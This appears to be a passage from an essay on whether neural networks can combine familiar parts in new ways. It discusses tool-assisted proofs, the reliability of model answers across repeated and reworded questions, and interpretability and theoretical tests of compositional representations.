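Marcus made a related point about the Riemann proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but noted that it depended on months of expert guidance, on Lean, and on a library with over two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubted that the method would carry over to fields such as medicine, which have nothing comparable. That is a reasonable doubt about how general the ability is, but it is a much narrower claim than saying that networks cannot combine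 familiar parts in new ways, because it implies that they can do so in mathematics with suitable help.

### Whether a network with tools is still conventional

A language model connected to Lean is still a conventional network, but the combined system is not, because people wrote Lean's rules by hand. Whether the system's success is evidence about networks depends on what Lean did.

In the grid test, a model might write a short program that defines the pattern for each adverb and then run it on a new verb. The model would have inferred the patterns, but the computer would have applied them to the new verb, which is the step critics say networks cannot reliably perform. The result would be good evidence of how useful the system is but poor evidence of what the network itself can do. The network still has to apply the patterns itself when it writes out its working, or when it uses a tool that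 only tells it whether its final answer is right.

Tools can also be used in training. If a program rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts, gradient descent still sets all the weights, and the finished model may no longer need Lean. Seidenberg and Elman's reply to Marcus also applies here, since feedback based on a rule does not build the rule into the network.

A practical test would run the same model in three ways: without tools, with a checker that reports only whether an answer is right or wrong, and with a tool that can run programs. Comparing the results would show what each tool contributes. Both sides would then have to distinguish the network from the system that includes its tools. A defender could not credit the network with what the program did. A critic who attributes every success with tools to symbolic methods could not use the failures of networks without tools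 to show what AI systems as a whole cannot do.

### Right once and right every time

A model may solve a problem once and fail when asked again or in slightly different words. Kelly and colleagues measured this with 136 groups of four closely related questions, most of which involve a picture. They tested 18 models without tools, asking each model every question six times, and calculated from the results how often it would get all four questions in a group right on each of four tries.

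| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Small differences in scores on a single try become large differences over 16 tries. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Yet each of these models could answer at least one of the four questions in nearly every group.

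A model that lacked an ability altogether should fail all four versions of a question, but when one of the best 12 models had trouble with any version, it usually had trouble with only one. Gemini 4 Carbon got a single version right on all four tries 93.8% of the time. If its success on each version were independent of the others, it would get all four versions right in 0.938⁴, or 77%, of groups, and the actual figure was only slightly higher.

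But random slips cannot explain all of the errors either. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. They gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, and only 11 on the other three versions combined. Something about how that version arranged the details caused the errors, since the models could handle the same kind of question in other forms. A model that had learned a general rule should not have this kind of gap. Griffiths and colleagues likewise list unexpected reactions to small changes in the input among the remaining weaknesses of neural networks.

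The percentages are a poor measure of how models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because people saw only one version of each question and answered it once. Nobody has yet tested them by the standard of 16 correct answers out of 16. They answered 90.8% of the questions they were given from the final set correctly. If the other versions were equally hard and people's mistakes were independent, a typical person would get all four versions of a question right only 68% of the time.

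Reliability therefore needs its own threshold. A model should count as having learned a rule only if it answers correctly across repeated tries and trivial changes, at least as consistently as people do. This is why the grid test counts a combination as correct only if the network gets it right for four different robots.

### What behavior cannot settle

Even a perfect score on the grid would not show how the network achieved it. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) argues that networks can pass such tests by learning how the tasks are distributed, without any strategy for combining parts. Li and Webb's networks illustrate this ambiguity, since some answered new sequences correctly without relying on the abstract code that others used. The difference matters because a shortcut might fail on combinations unlike any in the test, where a real rule would still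 work.

Looking inside the network can help tell the two apart. Suppose it represents a red circle as (2, 1), a red square as (2, 5) and a blue circle as (6, 1). Changing the red circle to a red square adds 4 to the second number. If the same change holds for every color, a blue square must be (6, 5), and any part of the network that reads shape from the second number will read the blue square's shape correctly too. If the network instead represents the blue square as (9, 0), it is still distinct from the other three, but the network is likely to misread it.

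Uselis and colleagues found a similar difference in their image networks. When a network had been trained on about a quarter of the pairs, a simple classifier trained on all the pairs could already read both properties from the network's internal activity. But the representations became nearly additive, as in the first case, only when the network had been trained on more than three-quarters of the pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs was also high at that point. They proved that if the representations are exactly additive, and those of the separate values are sufficiently independent, training on each value in two pairs is enough to get every other pair right.

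Redhardt and colleagues looked for a related pattern in four image generators. For each kind of prompt, they measured how easily a simple program could identify the requested parts from the generator's internal activity. This measure accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in how often the pictures were right. This result is only a correlation, and a network may contain information that it does not use.

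An intervention like Li and Webb's is more convincing. In the grid test, an experimenter could replace the network's internal code for one verb with the code for another. If the network combines parts, its answer should switch to the second verb's action but keep the adverb's pattern, even for held-out pairs. Before testing the held-out pairs, the experimenter could also use the internal codes to predict which ones the network will get wrong. Successful predictions would support conclusions about combinations nobody has tested.

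A proof could go further. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives two conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that a network will handle new combinations. The structure of the network's computation must match the way the task is built from parts, and each internal component must carry exactly the information it needs. An experimenter can check these conditions for the grid, because its structure is known. For photographs or everyday English, nobody knows the full set of parts and rules that the network would have to match. With a closed model, only the developer and any researchers it gives access to can look inside.
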